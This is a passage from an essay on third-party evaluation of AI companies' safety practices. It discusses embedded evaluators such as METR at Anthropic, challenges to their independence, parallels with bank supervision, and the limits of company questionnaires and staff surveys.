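| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | No approval of the public report; silent exit; redaction of non-public information | Not in METR's summary of the access |
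| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Veto and redaction of any part | None; the reviewers worked from a document |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | No veto; required redaction of certain categories | Anthropic encourages them; METR interviewed about 15 people |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, though not for being unfavourable | Allowed, but publishable only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |

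### Should the evaluator work inside the company?

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators inside a company can observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to employees. An embedded evaluator studying release reviews could attend a review meeting in June and ask about it that afternoon instead of in October. They could also approach a quiet engineer who would never answer a university's invitation. After a few months, they would know what "the usual elicitation" involves and would notice when an answer left something out.

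Evaluators could also see gradual changes that staff no longer notice. An evaluator who saw one test miss its deadline in March and three miss theirs in June could tell that the standard had slipped without hearing it from staff.

The objections are mostly about independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that professional rules would disqualify a financial auditor with comparable ties. METR also has only about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

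METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but that companies provide access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. Gyges points out that tokens are the main product the labs sell. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. However, Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR.

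The funding argument seems the weakest, since it depends on a long chain of organisations. The point about social ties and revocable access is much stronger, and METR's account of its pilot supports it. METR says it held back claims and let companies leave quietly to keep good relationships. An evaluator has little reason to say this if it isn't true, so the admission deserves a lot of weight.

However, METR has criticised Anthropic in public. It published a sharply critical review of Anthropic's staff survey in the spring, and in November it disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold. Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic announced that it would have no veto. METR's public criticisms don't show how often it decides not to criticise Anthropic, because nobody outside sees the claims it drops.

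Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work full-time inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal authority, but they can still grow too close to the people they supervise. After the 2008 crisis the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's team interviewed supervisors and found that they often deferred to the banks. One recalled seeing this deference begin within three weeks of starting the job.

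Using more than one evaluator would help, provided they don't share funders and friends. Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture, which has fewer social ties to AI researchers. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, an audit paid for by the company being audited could not reach the two highest levels of assurance.

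Rotating the evaluators every year or so would weaken their friendships with the engineers, but also the familiarity that makes embedding useful. A less disruptive precaution would be to have someone who doesn't work inside the company, and so doesn't see the engineers every day, read the interview notes and decide which claims are well enough supported to publish.

### What companies report about themselves

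Most outsiders never get to observe a lab from the inside, so some send the company a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, did this for its AI Safety Index, which grades companies on safety. The questionnaire combines fixed options with free-text boxes. OpenAI ticked yes when asked whether it had commissioned outside tests before releasing its o3 model, and named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It added that these testers had received early versions of the model as well as the final launch candidates.

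A company's written answer to a questionnaire has advantages over an interview. The company is accountable for the answer, every company gets the same question, and a researcher can check the answer with any organisations it names. But it is much weaker evidence of what the company does in practice. A company can accurately report that outsiders tested its model, even when one of its engineers knows that the results arrived too late to change anything. Whoever completes the form can also consult lawyers first, and no interviewer is there to ask what happened next.

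The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code lists signs of one, such as leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, room to challenge decisions about risk, and enough independence for the people who assess risk. It also mentions anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so, and internal reporting channels that people use.

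An anonymous staff survey reaches people who would refuse an interview. But the company runs it, and a result of 85% "comfortable" doesn't show whether the other 15% are new recruits who don't yet know which form to use or the evaluators who worked on the last launch. Breaking the results down by team would help, unless a team is so small that its members could be identified.

The number of safety concerns that staff report internally is hard to interpret. A lab with two reports in a year may have had little to report, or its staff may have been afraid to report concerns after seeing how a colleague who did so was treated. The figure alone is therefore weak evidence. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to find employees who had a concern but didn't report it, and ask them why.
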